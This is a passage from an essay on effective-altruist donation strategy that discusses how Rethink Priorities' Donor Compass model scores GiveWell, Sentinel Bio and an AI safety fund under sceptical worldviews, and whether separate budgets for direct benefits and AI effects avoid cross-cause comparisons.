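Moderate discounts also make very little difference when the stakes are astronomical. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* scores funds under an illustrative worldview in which only humans matter and effects beyond 500 years count at 10%. With March 2026 data, GiveWell's fund scores about 20,000. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity fund, scores about 10³¹, because preventing extinction saves so many future generations. For the two to score equally, the weight on effects beyond 500 years would have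 to be about 2 × 10⁻²⁸ instead of 10%.

A sceptical worldview can instead give less weight to the most extreme results. The model simulates each fund's impact many times. On one sceptical setting, results up to the 97.5th percentile count in full, those at the 99th percentile count for only 1%, and those above the 99.9th count for nothing. The scores then change like this:

| Fund | Expected value | Sceptical of the best results |
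|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview's AI fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

Under this setting, GiveWell's score hardly changes, while the score for AI safety work goes from enormously good to enormously bad, because the setting reduces only the best results and still counts any chance of backfiring in full. Multiplying by reliability discounts good and bad results equally, so it could never turn a positive score negative. Someone who distrusts extreme claims about AI should probably distrust claims of extreme harm too.

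### Combining worldviews

Suppose a donor has $10 million and gives the sceptical worldview an 80% chance of being right and the less sceptical one 20%. If the donor splits the money in proportion to those chances, GiveWell gets $8 million and Sentinel Bio gets $2 million. If the donor averages the two worldviews' scores instead, Sentinel Bio gets everything, because a fifth of 10³¹ is still enormous. On the published scores, Sentinel Bio would still get everything until the donor's confidence in the less sceptical worldview fell below about 4%.

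The Cross-Cause Fund runs six such methods and takes a weighted average of the allocations they recommend. At launch, it used nine methods and 14 worldviews. Five of those worldviews, with a combined weight of 30%, assigned no value to anything more than a century away. The choice of method can matter as much as the evidence about the charities. Davis acknowledges in *We Should be Uncertain about Cause Prioritization in Philanthropy* that this choice can significantly change the final result.

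Letting each worldview spend a share of the money is close to worldview diversification, which Karnofsky proposed for Open Philanthropy in 2016. A funder that finds several worldviews plausible puts substantial resources behind each, even if a simple expected-value calculation would favour only one. This limits the damage if the calculation is wrong. It also makes sense when the best opportunities in each field run out, since the first $10 million spent on a neglected problem usually does more good than the tenth $10 million.

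A donor can have one consistent worldview on which a life counts the same whether a bednet or a safer AI transition saves it. Separate budgets for direct benefits and AI effects therefore don't correspond to separate worldviews. This donor's reasons for keeping the budgets apart would have to be practical rather than moral, such as diminishing returns or a fear that speculative AI scores will outweigh everything else.

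### Do separate budgets avoid the comparison?

One objection to separate budgets is that someone still has to decide how big each should be, which requires comparing AI effects with direct benefits. Suppose a donor splits $2 million equally between bednets and biosurveillance, and returns don't diminish. Moving $1 million from bednets to biosurveillance would lose 60 points of direct benefit and gain 29.8 points of discounted AI effect. If the donor thinks neither budget should grow at the other's expense, they are implicitly valuing an AI point at about two direct points.

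Rethink Priorities similarly criticises funders who divide their money by cause before looking for the best projects within each cause. It estimates that 98% of effective altruists' research on priorities in 2025 followed this approach. A fixed split can go out of date as the best projects in one cause are funded, and a poor project in a favoured cause may get money before an excellent one elsewhere. The Cross-Cause Fund's model therefore allocates $2 million at a time and recalculates after each step. The objection still partly applies, because the weights the fund's staff give to worldviews also influence how much each cause receives.

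Separate budgets make it harder for people to get AI funding by relabeling their work. A malaria charity that wants money from the AI budget has to compete with alignment research, and can't use the children it saves to make up for a weak case about AI. A donor can also judge each budget by its own results. Donors may do better to set the split between budgets openly, even by rough judgment, than to use an exchange rate that depends on an estimate of how many people will be alive in the year 3000.

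Strictly separate budgets can miss projects that are good for both aims. A fourth project might have a direct benefit of 90 and a discounted AI effect of 24. Its total of 114 would be higher than any other discounted total in the table, but bednets would win the direct budget and biosurveillance would win the AI budget.

The two budgets could share the cost. Bednets deliver 100 direct points for the same money, so the direct budget should pay up to 90% of the fourth project's cost. Biosurveillance delivers 30 AI points, so the AI budget should pay up to 80%. Together, these contributions would more than cover the project. Ministry training wouldn't be funded, because the two budgets would pay at most 20% and 30% of its cost.

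The offers also depend on what else the AI budget could buy. If a direct AI project of the same cost had a discounted AI effect of 60, the offer from the AI budget would be only 40% of the fourth project's cost. Together with the 90% from the direct budget, that would still be enough to fund the project. But the combined offer for biosurveillance would fall to 90% of its cost, so it would not be funded.
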